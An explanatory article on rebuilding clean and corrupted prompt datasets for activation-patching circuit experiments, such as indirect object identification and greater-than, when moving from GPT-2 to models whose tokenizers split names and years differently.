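# Rebuilding clean and corrupted prompt datasets when a circuit experiment moves to a model with a different tokenizer

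## What are clean and corrupted prompts, and why does the tokenizer matter to them?

A circuit is a small part of a language model's computation graph that carries out one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink. Researchers look for circuits by running the model on pairs of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour they want to explain. The corrupted prompt (some papers say counterfactual prompt) is the same text with one controlled change, usually to a name or a number, which changes the right answer or removes it. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation (an internal value) from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. Patching an activation that carries the changed fact should change the output a lot.

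A tokenizer is a fixed procedure that splits a prompt into tokens, the units of text a model reads. Most model families have their own tokenizers, so a name or a year that is one token in one model may be two or more in another. A pair of clean and corrupted prompts that works in the model where researchers first found a circuit (the source model) may therefore not work when someone repeats the experiment on another model (the target model), even if the wording is identical.

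### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

Many tokenizers build on byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many merges as the developer has chosen. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare words stay in pieces. In the paper's toy example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first few merges produce "low" and the ending "er", so the unseen word "lower" is split into those two pieces.

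A tokenizer's merges depend on its training text. Sennrich and colleagues warned that in translation, separate encodings for two languages may split the same name differently, which makes it harder for the model to match the pieces. Two language models with separately trained tokenizers can also split the same name differently.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe the tokenizer for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They ran the procedure on bytes, which have only 256 possible values, so the tokenizer can encode any string with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They blocked merges between different kinds of character because common words were otherwise taking up several vocabulary slots each ("dog.", "dog!", "dog?"), but they made an exception for spaces. A GPT-2 token therefore often includes the space before a word, and "Mary" with that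 space is a different token from "Mary" without it.

How a tokenizer splits a number can also depend on how common the number is. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) point out in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that GPT-2's tokenizer always keeps 1700 as one token in normal text but splits a less common year, such as 1732, into "17" and "32". GPT-2 was trained on these splits. A digit-level tokenizer makes every digit its own token, so both years become four tokens.

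### Attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream

The circuits described below come from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how these parts fit together. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and each layer adds its results to it.

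An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream at some positions and writing to it at another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

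Each position in a prompt holds one token, so a name split into two tokens has two residual streams. If a later attention head uses the whole name, some part of the model must first combine the information from both tokens.

### Activation patching on one prompt

The best-known test case is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2's tokenizer cuts this prompt into 14 tokens, and four of the positions have names:

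| Name | Role | Token | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO | indirect object | Mary | 2 |
| S1 | first mention of the subject | John | 4 |
| S2 | second mention of the subject | John | 10 |
| END | last token of the prompt | to | 14 |

The corrupted prompt changes the name at S2, so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a similar pair with the names swapped. Other corruptions replace all the names or add noise, and they isolate different effects.

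1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the output of a single attention head at END, overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. Everything after that point computes as usual.
4. See how far the output has moved back towards "Mary". Then repeat for the next head, until the whole model has had its turn.

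Researchers usually measure the output with the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to other measures for two main reasons. First, a component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure leaves out how the model knows that a name should come next. Second, the residual stream is a sum, so each component adds its own roughly fixed amount to the difference.

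Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model in its 2026 run of the task. The lower figure probably comes from a stricter test, in which the right name must have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

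Raw logit differences are hard to compare between prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put them on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. As an invented example, suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 in the patched run. The score is then (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. The formula remains in use, for instance in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a paper on how models count the letters in a word.

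If a patch in the invented example only damaged the model, so that it no longer favoured either name, the logit difference would be 0 and the score would be 0.5, the same as for a half recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the logits of the individual answers.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, in which case the score starts at 1 and falls as the patch disrupts the behaviour. Patching clean into corrupted (denoising) tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted into clean (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give very different results. Suppose component C gives the right output only when A and B are both right. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't fix the output,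 because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of the two to be right, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A has no visible effect because B is still right. A replication that patches in the opposite direction from the original can therefore find different components even when the models don't differ.

### Two circuits in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit to 26 attention heads with path patching, a refinement in which the replaced activation acts only along chosen connections. Duplicate token heads, active at S2, attend back to S1 and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads, active at END, attend to S2 and use that signal to make the name mover heads attend less to both mentions of the subject. The name mover heads, also active at END, attend to the remaining name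 and copy it to the output.

Some smaller groups of heads support these. Induction heads do the same job as the duplicate token heads, but by attending from S2 to the token directly after S1, where previous token heads have left a copy of the subject's name. Backup name mover heads take over when the regular ones are missing. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which makes this a real example of the toy circuit in which either component is enough. When they instead knocked out the heads outside the circuit, 87% of the model's logit difference remained.

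Much of the information passing through this circuit is about position. The S-inhibition heads send a token signal for which name is repeated and a position signal for where that name first appears. Wang and colleagues inverted each signal separately by patching in signals from altered sentences, and found that the logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T. P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. T takes the same values for the token signal, and is 0 for a random name. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name does. Signals from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the position signal seems to depend on the number of tokens between S1 and S2.

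Later work also keeps returning to the greater-than circuit. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", using only years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens. Any ending above 32 is a sensible continuation. Because so many answers are correct, a single logit difference is not enough, so they used the probability difference, which is the total probability of all two-digit endings above the start year's minus that of all the others. It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817. However, probabilities respond unevenly to changes inside the model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

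The corrupted prompts in this experiment have "01" in place of the last two digits of the start year. A component that receives "01" raises the probability of every later year, including wrong ones. In the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the prompt to the token with the start year's last two digits (YY) and pass its value to the MLPs of the last four layers (8 to 11). MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the probability of years above YY, while MLP 8 acts mostly through the other three. When only the circuit's own connections carried the true start year and everything else received "01", the probability difference was still 72.7%. Reversing this arrangement lowered it to −36.6%.

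### What the experiments need from the tokenizer

Both experiments depend on how GPT-2's tokenizer happens to split their prompts. With this tokenizer, the answer is a single token, the two prompts in each pair line up token by token, and the researcher knows the position of the token that holds the changed fact.

The logit difference compares two entries in the model's list of next-token scores, so each answer needs its own entry. Wang and colleagues drew their names from a list of 100 English first names, all one token long, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives the single-token answer as one reason for choosing the task, since it makes success easy to score. If a tokenizer split both "Martin" and "Martha" after "Mart", the next token would be the same for either answer, and the logit difference would be zero regardless of what the model had computed. The probability difference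 has the same weakness because it adds up the probabilities of two-digit endings, which the model can only supply in one step if each ending is one token.

A different tokenizer can break the position alignment between clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose the target model's tokenizer splits "Mary" into "Mar" and "y" but leaves "John" whole. The clean prompt above contains "Mary" once and grows to 15 tokens, while the corrupted prompt contains it twice and grows to 16. Position 12 is then "gave" in the clean prompt and "y" in the corrupted one, and END moves to position 15 in the first and 16 in the second. Code that patches by position number may run without an error and replace one word's activation with another's.

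Researchers commonly avoid this problem when they build the prompts. Zhang and Nanda use replacement tokens that keep the sequence length equal. Prompts of equal length can still be misaligned, because if one item gains a token and another loses one, everything between them shifts. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which studies how the model Gemma-2 2B learns a task from examples in its prompt, therefore keeps the token count of each input and output the same. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves two kinds of corruption out of its patching experiments because they change the token count, and drops any remaining pair whose lengths differ. Some subjects rule out such filters. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the prompts differ in time spans and reward amounts, which often take different numbers of tokens, so the experiment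 has to map positions from one prompt to the other.

Token positions must also align across examples when a method averages over them. Wang and colleagues knocked out attention heads by replacing their activations at each position with the mean at that position across sentences from the same template. They chose one-token words so that each position in a template always held the same part of the sentence.

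Researchers also need to know which token carries the changed fact. In the indirect object pair it is S2, and in greater-than it is YY, so the researchers could check that the right heads attend there. When a name spans two tokens, the information that identifies it may be in the first, the last, or both together. The induction heads attend to the token after S1, which is then the second half of the name. Factual recall illustrates how hard such cases are to interpret, because its subjects ("The Eiffel Tower") routinely span several tokens. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL at every position and compared the summed effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference on the same prompts.

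## Which names can the indirect object task use in a new model?

Researchers still run the indirect object task with single-token names, as in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which covers six models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1. But the tokenizer determines which names are a single token. Anyone repeating the experiment can pick new names for each model, keep only names that are one token in every model, or find a way to use longer names. This choice affects what conclusions the resulting circuit can support.

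### How tokenizers split names

A tokenizer's vocabulary size affects whether it has a single token for a name, as does the name's frequency in the training text. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) compares Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, with Llama-3, which has 128,000. Llama-2's tokenizer splits the surname "Monk" into "Mon" and "k". Capitalization also matters, since the same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

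A name's position in the sentence also affects whether it is a single token. Many tokens include a leading space, which a name at the start of the prompt lacks, so the tokenizer may split the name there even if it is one token later in the prompt. In an example from Northeastern University course notes, the text "Shakespeare was a" begins with the tokens "Sh" and "akespeare", while the tokens for "was" and "a" include their spaces. Most indirect object prompts avoid this problem by starting with a word like "When" or "After". A demonstration for TransformerLens, a software library for circuit experiments, shows that GPT-2 tokenizes "John" and "Mary" in such a prompt as one token each, with the space included. If a template began "John and Mary went", the first "John" would be a different token from the second, and the duplicate token heads would no longer have an identical token to match.

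The table shows how tokenizers split some names in running text. The entries for "John" and "Nick" come from *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who checked its names on four models.

| Name | Tokenizer | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | John | Mueller and colleagues |
| Nick | GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | Nick | Mueller and colleagues |
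| Mary | GPT-2 | Mary | TransformerLens |
| Monk | Llama-2 | Mon + k | Feucht and colleagues |
| Calgary | Llama-2 | Cal + g + ary | Feucht and colleagues |

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran almost half a million first names, mostly from Florida voter records, through the tokenizers of 12 models. The number of single-token names ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya-Expanse-32B.

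These totals overstate how many names the indirect object task can use, because they include any name that was one token in at least one of eight variants of capitalisation and leading space. The task needs the variant with a capital letter and a leading space. For that variant alone, Aya's count falls to 14,528, Llama-3.1's from 9,131 to 5,148, and DeepSeek's to zero. The zero is probably an artefact of the check, as it would mean that DeepSeek splits even "John". A name list compiled for another purpose may include names that the tokenizer splits in the task's prompts, so the names need testing in the form the prompts use.

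### A pool for each model or a common pool

The simplest remedy is to filter names separately for each model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) did this to compare the circuits of two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. For each model, Venkatesh sampled 500 sentences from a public collection of 26 million indirect object prompts and kept only those in which both names were one token. The prompts then suit each model's tokenizer, but the two families may end up with different names, which could be one reason for any difference between their circuits.

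The alternative is a common pool of names that are each one token in every model. Mueller and colleagues took this approach in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which they built to compare interpretability methods on fixed data. One track scores methods that find circuits, and the other scores methods that find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. MIB has four tasks, and its main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

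For the indirect object task, Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 prompts from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Some of this material overlaps with the original dataset by Wang and colleagues, and the team took the rest from ChatGPT and checked it by hand. They also put every name into the prompt "I am {name}" and confirmed that the name was one token in all their models. This tests the name with a leading space, as in the template "After {name} and {name} spent some time at the {place}", but doesn't cover templates that open with a name, where there is no leading space.

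They then divided the names and templates into four non-overlapping groups for training, validation, a public test and a private test, so a method can't do well on the private test just by adapting to particular names. Every prompt also has a fixed set of eight counterfactuals, so everyone who uses the benchmark patches with the same pairs.

With a common pool of names, the text is identical for every model, so differences between names can't explain differences between circuits. But the pool depends on which models are compared. Nayeem and Rafiei found 7,460 names that were single tokens across seven open-weight model families, but only 4,052 across all 12 tokenizers, which also include DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. Even 4,052 is far more than the 100 names Wang and colleagues used, so a shortage is unlikely in English. The bigger problem is that adding a model may force researchers to drop some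 names, and the older results would then be from a different dataset.

Nayeem and Rafiei provide some evidence on how much the choice of name pool changes the results, although they were not studying circuits. They built 200 pairs of first names in which one name is a single token and the other is two or three tokens, and matched the two on frequency, length and demographic associations. They inserted each name into a short text, such as a job application or a patient's notes, and measured how strongly an intermediate layer of the model favoured adjectives like "promising" over ones like "weak".

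When they extended this experiment to eight models, each model had between 63 and 71 eligible pairs in the half of the data reserved for evaluation, but only 47 pairs were eligible in all eight. They ran the analysis on each model's own eligible pairs and again on the 47 shared pairs, and the broad pattern was the same. Every gap between single-token and split names kept its direction, except for a few that were practically zero. Some gaps changed in size. In the hiring task, the gap for Phi-4 rose from 0.301 to 0.421 on the shared pairs. Two small gaps in the medical task, for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-3 4B, were no longer clearly different from zero, which may reflect the smaller sample.

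This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the 47 common pairs make up two thirds to three quarters of each model's set, so the two analyses were unlikely to disagree much. Two separately filtered name pools for the indirect object task could overlap far less.

### Single-token names are not typical names

Both remedies favour common names. In a sample of 7,469 fairly common first names, Nayeem and Rafiei estimated the odds that at least one of the 12 tokenizers has a single token for a name. An increase of one standard deviation in log frequency multiplied the odds by 2.94, while an increase of one standard deviation in length roughly halved them. With frequency and length held constant, names associated with men had 3.36 times the odds of names associated with women, and names associated with non-Hispanic Black people had 0.42 times the odds of names associated with non-Hispanic white people.

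Using only names that are a single token in every tokenizer makes the imbalance worse. Among names associated with white men, 64.8% are a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, compared with 12.1% of names associated with Black women, a ratio of about five. The shares that are a single token in all 12 are 14.9% and 1.4%, a ratio of more than ten.

A circuit found using single-token names is only known to work for those names. Replicating the result on another model doesn't extend it to other names if both experiments left out the same ones. The circuit may work the same way for all names, since the task only requires the model to copy a name that appeared earlier. But the model has had less training on rare names, and it needs extra computation for names that span several tokens.

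### What changes if longer names stay in

The first difficulty is scoring, since two names may share their first token, like "Martin" and "Martha" in the earlier example. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) score only the first token of each answer in a word-copying task and exclude word pairs with the same first token. The same rule would work for names, but the score would only test whether the model predicts the first token of the right name.

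To score the whole name, one can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier pieces already in place:

log P(name) = log P(first token) + log P(second token | first token) + …

Every term is zero or negative, so an extra token can lower the total but never raise it. Suppose the right answer is "Emilee", split into "Emi" and "lee", and the wrong one is "John", a single token. The model gives "Emi" a probability of 0.5 and "John" 0.4. After "Emi", it gives "lee" a probability of 0.7.

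| Score | Emilee | John | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.50 | 0.40 | Emilee |
| Summed log-probability | −1.05 | −0.92 | John |
| Mean log-probability per token | −0.52 | −0.92 | Emilee |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, but the summed score reverses the result. Dividing the score by the number of tokens removes the penalty for length but tends to favour long names, because the later pieces of a name are usually easy to predict from the first. A fairer comparison would use two names with the same number of tokens, or use every pair in both roles so that the longer name is the correct answer half the time.

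Another option is exact match, which Mueller and colleagues use for arithmetic answers that span several tokens. They let the model generate as many tokens as the right answer has and count the output as correct only if every token matches. This measures accuracy clearly, but it can miss the effect of a patch that considerably raises the probability of the right answer without making it the top choice.

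Scoring whole names also complicates the patching. The model predicts the second piece at a new position, one place after END, so the researcher must feed in the first piece and decide whether to patch at the new position too. The sum is also less convenient than the logit difference because it doesn't divide neatly into one contribution from each component at a single position.

The model's processing also changes, because it has to combine the pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied where this happens, mainly in Llama-2 7B. They split words that are normally one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the internal state at the last piece with the model's embeddings of whole words. By layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time.

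Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no whole-word embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the hidden state at each word's last token into a new prompt designed to make the model repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it did not produce the full word with the state from any layer.

Feucht and colleagues found related evidence in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to recover the current token and its neighbours from the internal state at each position. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or well-known name, but not at other tokens. The researchers interpret this "erasure" as a trace of the model replacing the separate pieces with a representation of the whole.

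Both results suggest that a researcher who patches a multi-token name should look at its last token, after the very first layers. This is only a rule of thumb for the indirect object task, because Feucht and colleagues tested only entities the models know and leave open what happens with people who are not famous. The names in the task's prompts don't refer to particular people, and those that a tokenizer splits are often rare. Kaplan and colleagues could also never recover some words, which shows that the last token may not always represent the whole word.

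Copying the name to the output may then involve different attention heads. In their dual-route experiments, Feucht and colleagues compared two kinds of induction head in four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token induction heads attend to the next piece and copy it, one piece at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the word as a whole.

To find the second kind of head, they put a multi-token phrase after a sequence of random tokens, then repeated the sequence. In the corrupted prompt, they replaced every token in the first half with a different one. They patched each head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run at the position just before the phrase should reappear, and measured the probability of the phrase's second token, with its first token already in place. A head that raises this probability must carry information about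 more than the next token. Few heads ranked among the best of both kinds.

In Llama-2 7B, removing only the concept heads damaged translation but left exact copying intact, while removing only the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either group of heads was enough. With single-token words, the separation between the two groups was weaker but still visible.

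The indirect object task also requires the model to copy a word exactly, so multi-token names could pass along either route. If they do, knocking out one set of heads might have little effect because the other set takes over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. A researcher who used single-token names in the source model and longer names in the target model could then find different heads and wrongly attribute the difference to the models. None of these experiments used the indirect object task, so this risk is unconfirmed, but it is a good reason to analyse name lengths separately if a dataset mixes them. Averaging by position would also require a common role label for all the tokens of a name, as *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

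### Keeping only the prompts a model gets right

After choosing the names, many researchers filter the dataset again to drop prompts that the model answers wrongly. Haklay and colleagues do this in their greater-than experiment. In MIB's track on locating variables, Mueller and colleagues require correct answers on the counterfactual prompts as well. These filters make sense because patching has nothing to restore if the clean prompt doesn't produce the behaviour. The difference between the clean and corrupted scores may then be close to zero or negative, which makes the normalised patching score meaningless.

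But this filter selects prompts by what each model can do, so two models that start with the same dataset can end up with different ones. When Feucht and colleagues filtered a set of factual prompts this way, 5,063 were left for Llama-2 7B and 5,495 for Llama-3 8B.

The choice of prompts can have a large effect on the measured circuit. Venkatesh asked models to complete simple facts and counted how many attention heads had to be knocked out, one after another, before accuracy fell by 80%. For Pythia-6.9B, the count was 4 on the 357 facts that this model got right, but 93 on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models got right. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the choice of facts. Venkatesh attributes it to difficulty, since even the smallest model knows the shared facts. For all three Qwen2.5 models, one head was enough on either set. Comparing the families on shared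 facts would therefore show a much larger contrast between Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B (93 heads against 1) than using each model's own facts (4 against 1).

Filtering out the prompts a model gets wrong also makes it impossible to learn why it fails on them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* instead examines the roughly one in five indirect object prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

Mueller and colleagues used two definitions of a correct answer when they tested their models on the indirect object task. In free generation, the model must rank the correct name above every other token in the vocabulary. In ranked choice, it only has to rank that name above the other candidate name.

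| Model | Free generation | Ranked choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The largest model has the lowest score in free generation, but this doesn't mean that it confuses the two names. Words like "the" or "his" are also good continuations of "gave a drink to", and a model that ranks one of them first fails the free test. The score of 0.71 therefore depends on both whether the model predicts a name at this point and whether it picks the right one. The score of 1.00 depends only on whether it picks the right name, and is closer to what the logit difference measures, as Mueller and colleagues point out.

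Free-generation scores also depend on the prompts. GPT-2 small's score of 0.92 is well above the 79.7% reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. If both used the same strict test, the difference must come from the names and templates.

Filtering by free generation would remove 29% of the prompts for Llama-3.1 8B and 1% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, even though both models started with the same names and rank the right name first. The prompts left for Llama would be those where it predicts a name next, which the logit difference does not measure. Ranked choice is therefore a more suitable filter for a circuit experiment that uses the logit difference, and it would remove almost none of the prompts in this dataset.

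## Why does the greater-than task break when years are split differently?

Many newer tokenizers split numbers by a fixed rule, so every four-digit year splits in the same place. If that place isn't the middle, no selection of years can reproduce the original greater-than prompts. The indirect object task is easier to move to a new model because a researcher can drop the names that split badly and still have plenty left.

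### How the dataset fits GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues generated all their prompts from one template, "The war lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the last two digits. They replaced "war" with any of 120 nouns for things that last, such as "dynasty" or "expedition". XX ranges from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98.

These limits come from GPT-2's tokenizer, which keeps 1700, other multiples of 100, and years in the twentieth century as single tokens. Hanna and colleagues dropped all of these years because they never appeared in two pieces during the model's training. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start years of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that the tokenizer normally splits in two.

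Anyone rebuilding the dataset should use the tokenizer to determine which years belong, because the printed ranges leave some doubt. The paper gives seven centuries with 97 endings each, which makes at most 679 start years, but it also describes drawing from 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899.

The "01" in the corrupted prompts is the lowest ending that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps as a separate token, so the change affects only one token and the prompt length stays the same. With "00", the tokenizer would have merged the year into a single token, shifting every later token.

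The circuit's attention heads also attend less to the YY position when it holds "01" than when it holds most other endings, so the corruption changes where the heads attend as well as the value they pass on. Hanna and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Corrupting only the inputs that determine where the heads attend (the queries and keys) reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, while corrupting the content they copy (the values) disrupted the circuit entirely.

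### The same prompts in Llama 3

Haklay and colleagues ran the greater-than prompts on two models. GPT-2 small was 100% accurate, and the far larger Llama-3-8B was 0.0% accurate.

Llama 3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits plus one, so 1732 becomes 173 + 2. But the prompt ends with the two-digit token "17", which must be followed by another two-digit token. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the model had presumably never seen this sequence in training. It generated whitespace instead and gave the right answer a low probability. This problem affects every year in the dataset for Llama 3. GPT-2 has the same problem with 1700, so Hanna and colleagues excluded that year.

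The score of zero therefore doesn't show that Llama-3-8B can't compare years. Haklay and colleagues attributed it to an incompatibility between the tokenizer and the task, and looked for the greater-than circuit only in GPT-2 small.

A check on token counts would not have caught this. In each model, all the years in the dataset have the same number of tokens, so the prompts line up with each other. The digits also take two tokens in both models, but one model splits 1732 into 17 + 32 and the other into 173 + 2.

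A better check is to tokenize a finished sentence, such as one ending "to the year 1745", and compare its tokens with the prompt's. In GPT-2, the finished sentence consists of the prompt's tokens followed by "45". In Llama 3, it ends in "174" and "5", so the prompt's final token, "17", is gone.

### How model families split numbers

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists the rules that eleven models and model families from 2020 to 2024 use to split numbers. Three later papers cover newer models. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) describes the change from older Llama models to Llama 3.1. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compares five families, including Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) covers Granite 4.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4.

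| Rule | 1732 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency | 17 + 32 in GPT-2 | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, OLMo (2024) |
| Up to three digits at a time, from the left | 173 + 2 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 |
| One digit at a time | 1 + 7 + 3 + 2 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and 4, Qwen2.5, Qwen 3.5, Phi-3.5-mini |

Knowing the model family isn't enough to predict how a tokenizer splits numbers, since Llama changed its rule between versions 2 and 3. Frequency-based tokenizers split numbers irregularly even within one model. Singh and Strouse point out that GPT-3's tokenizer has a token for 710 but not for 711.

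Models with the same splitting rule can also differ in detail. Granite 4.2, like Llama 3, has tokens for all numbers of one to three digits, but Sah gives its normal split of 1245 as 1 + 245, with the groups counted from the right. According to Cacioli, Mistral and Phi-3.5 use a separate token for the space before a number, so the digits split as they do in Gemma but every position after the space shifts by one.

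### 1732 against 1701

The clean and corrupted start years from the original experiment differ in different places under each rule:

| Split | Clean year | Corrupted year | Tokens that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17 + 32 | 17 + 01 | 32 → 01 |
| Llama 3 | 173 + 2 | 170 + 1 | 173 → 170 and 2 → 1 |
| Digit-level | 1 + 7 + 3 + 2 | 1 + 7 + 0 + 1 | 3 → 0 and 2 → 1 |

In GPT-2, the start year has one token for the century, which is the same in both prompts, and another that contains everything that changes. In Llama 3, the two prompts share no start-year tokens, and the token 173 combines the unchanged century with the changed decade.

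The number of changed tokens now depends on the year. Of the 97 endings from 02 to 98, 80 change two tokens under either of the newer rules. The nine endings 11, 21, ..., 91 already end in 1, so only the earlier token changes. For the eight endings from 02 to 09, only the last token changes. A patching result averaged over all years at one position would mix these cases. Keeping only the 80 endings that change both tokens avoids this, as does patching the two positions together before testing them one at a time.

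The split also matters to how the circuit works. When Hanna and colleagues converted the outputs of the circuit's attention heads into scores for vocabulary tokens, YY scored highest. For a war that began in 1732, the heads put something close to "32" into the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of larger endings. GPT-2's embeddings of the two-digit tokens lie roughly in numerical order, apart from a separate cluster for 02 to 09, so much of the information about size is available before the first layer.

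A digit-level model has no token for 32. Either an early layer combines the 3 and the 2, perhaps at the position of the 2, or the heads move the two digits separately. The target model could compare years well and still have no head that matches those in GPT-2. There is also some doubt about how much GPT-2 depends on the ordered representation. When Hanna and colleagues removed all the information about YY that a linear method could extract from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

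### A metric for digit-level models

A digit-level model can use the original prompts, because "17" followed by another digit is the usual split of a year. Only the metric fails, since the answer now takes two steps. After a start year of 1732, the next token is the tens digit of the end year:

- 4 to 9 are valid, whatever digit comes next.
- 0 to 2 are invalid.
- 3 is undecided, because 1733 to 1739 are valid and 1730 to 1732 are not.

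The simplest score leaves out the undecided digit:

first-step score = P(4 to 9) − P(0 to 2)

For other start years, the undecided digit is the start year's own tens digit. If the start year ends in 9, repeating its tens digit is always invalid. For example, no year beginning with 173 comes after 1739.

This score needs only one run of the model, but it is one-sided for 16 of the 97 endings. Start years from 1702 to 1708 have no clearly invalid tens digit, so their score can never be negative, and those from 1790 to 1798 have no clearly valid one, so their score can never be positive.

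The score also ignores some of the most likely answers. GPT-2's probabilities drop off 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because most of the events in the prompts don't last longer than that. If the target model has a similar preference, then for a start year of 1732, much of its probability will go to the years 1733 to 1739, which all begin with the undecided digit. For a start year of 1738, the score ignores only 1739. The score would then vary with the last digit of the start year even if the model compares every pair of years equally well.

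A second step fixes both problems. The probability of a complete ending is the probability of its tens digit times the probability of its units digit once the tens digit is in place:

P(45) = P(4) × P(5 | 4)

Doing this for all endings from 00 to 99 and subtracting the total for 00 to 32 from the total for 33 to 99 gives the original probability difference. This is the same chain rule used for multi-token names, but there is no penalty for length here because every ending has two digits.

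The full calculation takes ten extra runs, one for each tens digit. If the model almost always follows a tens digit with another digit, one extra run is enough, since the units digit matters only after a 3:

probability difference = first-step score + P(3) × [P(3 to 9 | 3) − P(0 to 2 | 3)]

Suppose the model assigns a total probability of 0.50 to the tens digits 4–9, 0.40 to 3, 0.05 to 0–2, and 0.05 to other tokens. The first-step score is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. After a 3, the model assigns 0.90 to the units digits 3–9 and 0.10 to 0–2, so the probability difference is 0.45 + 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.77.

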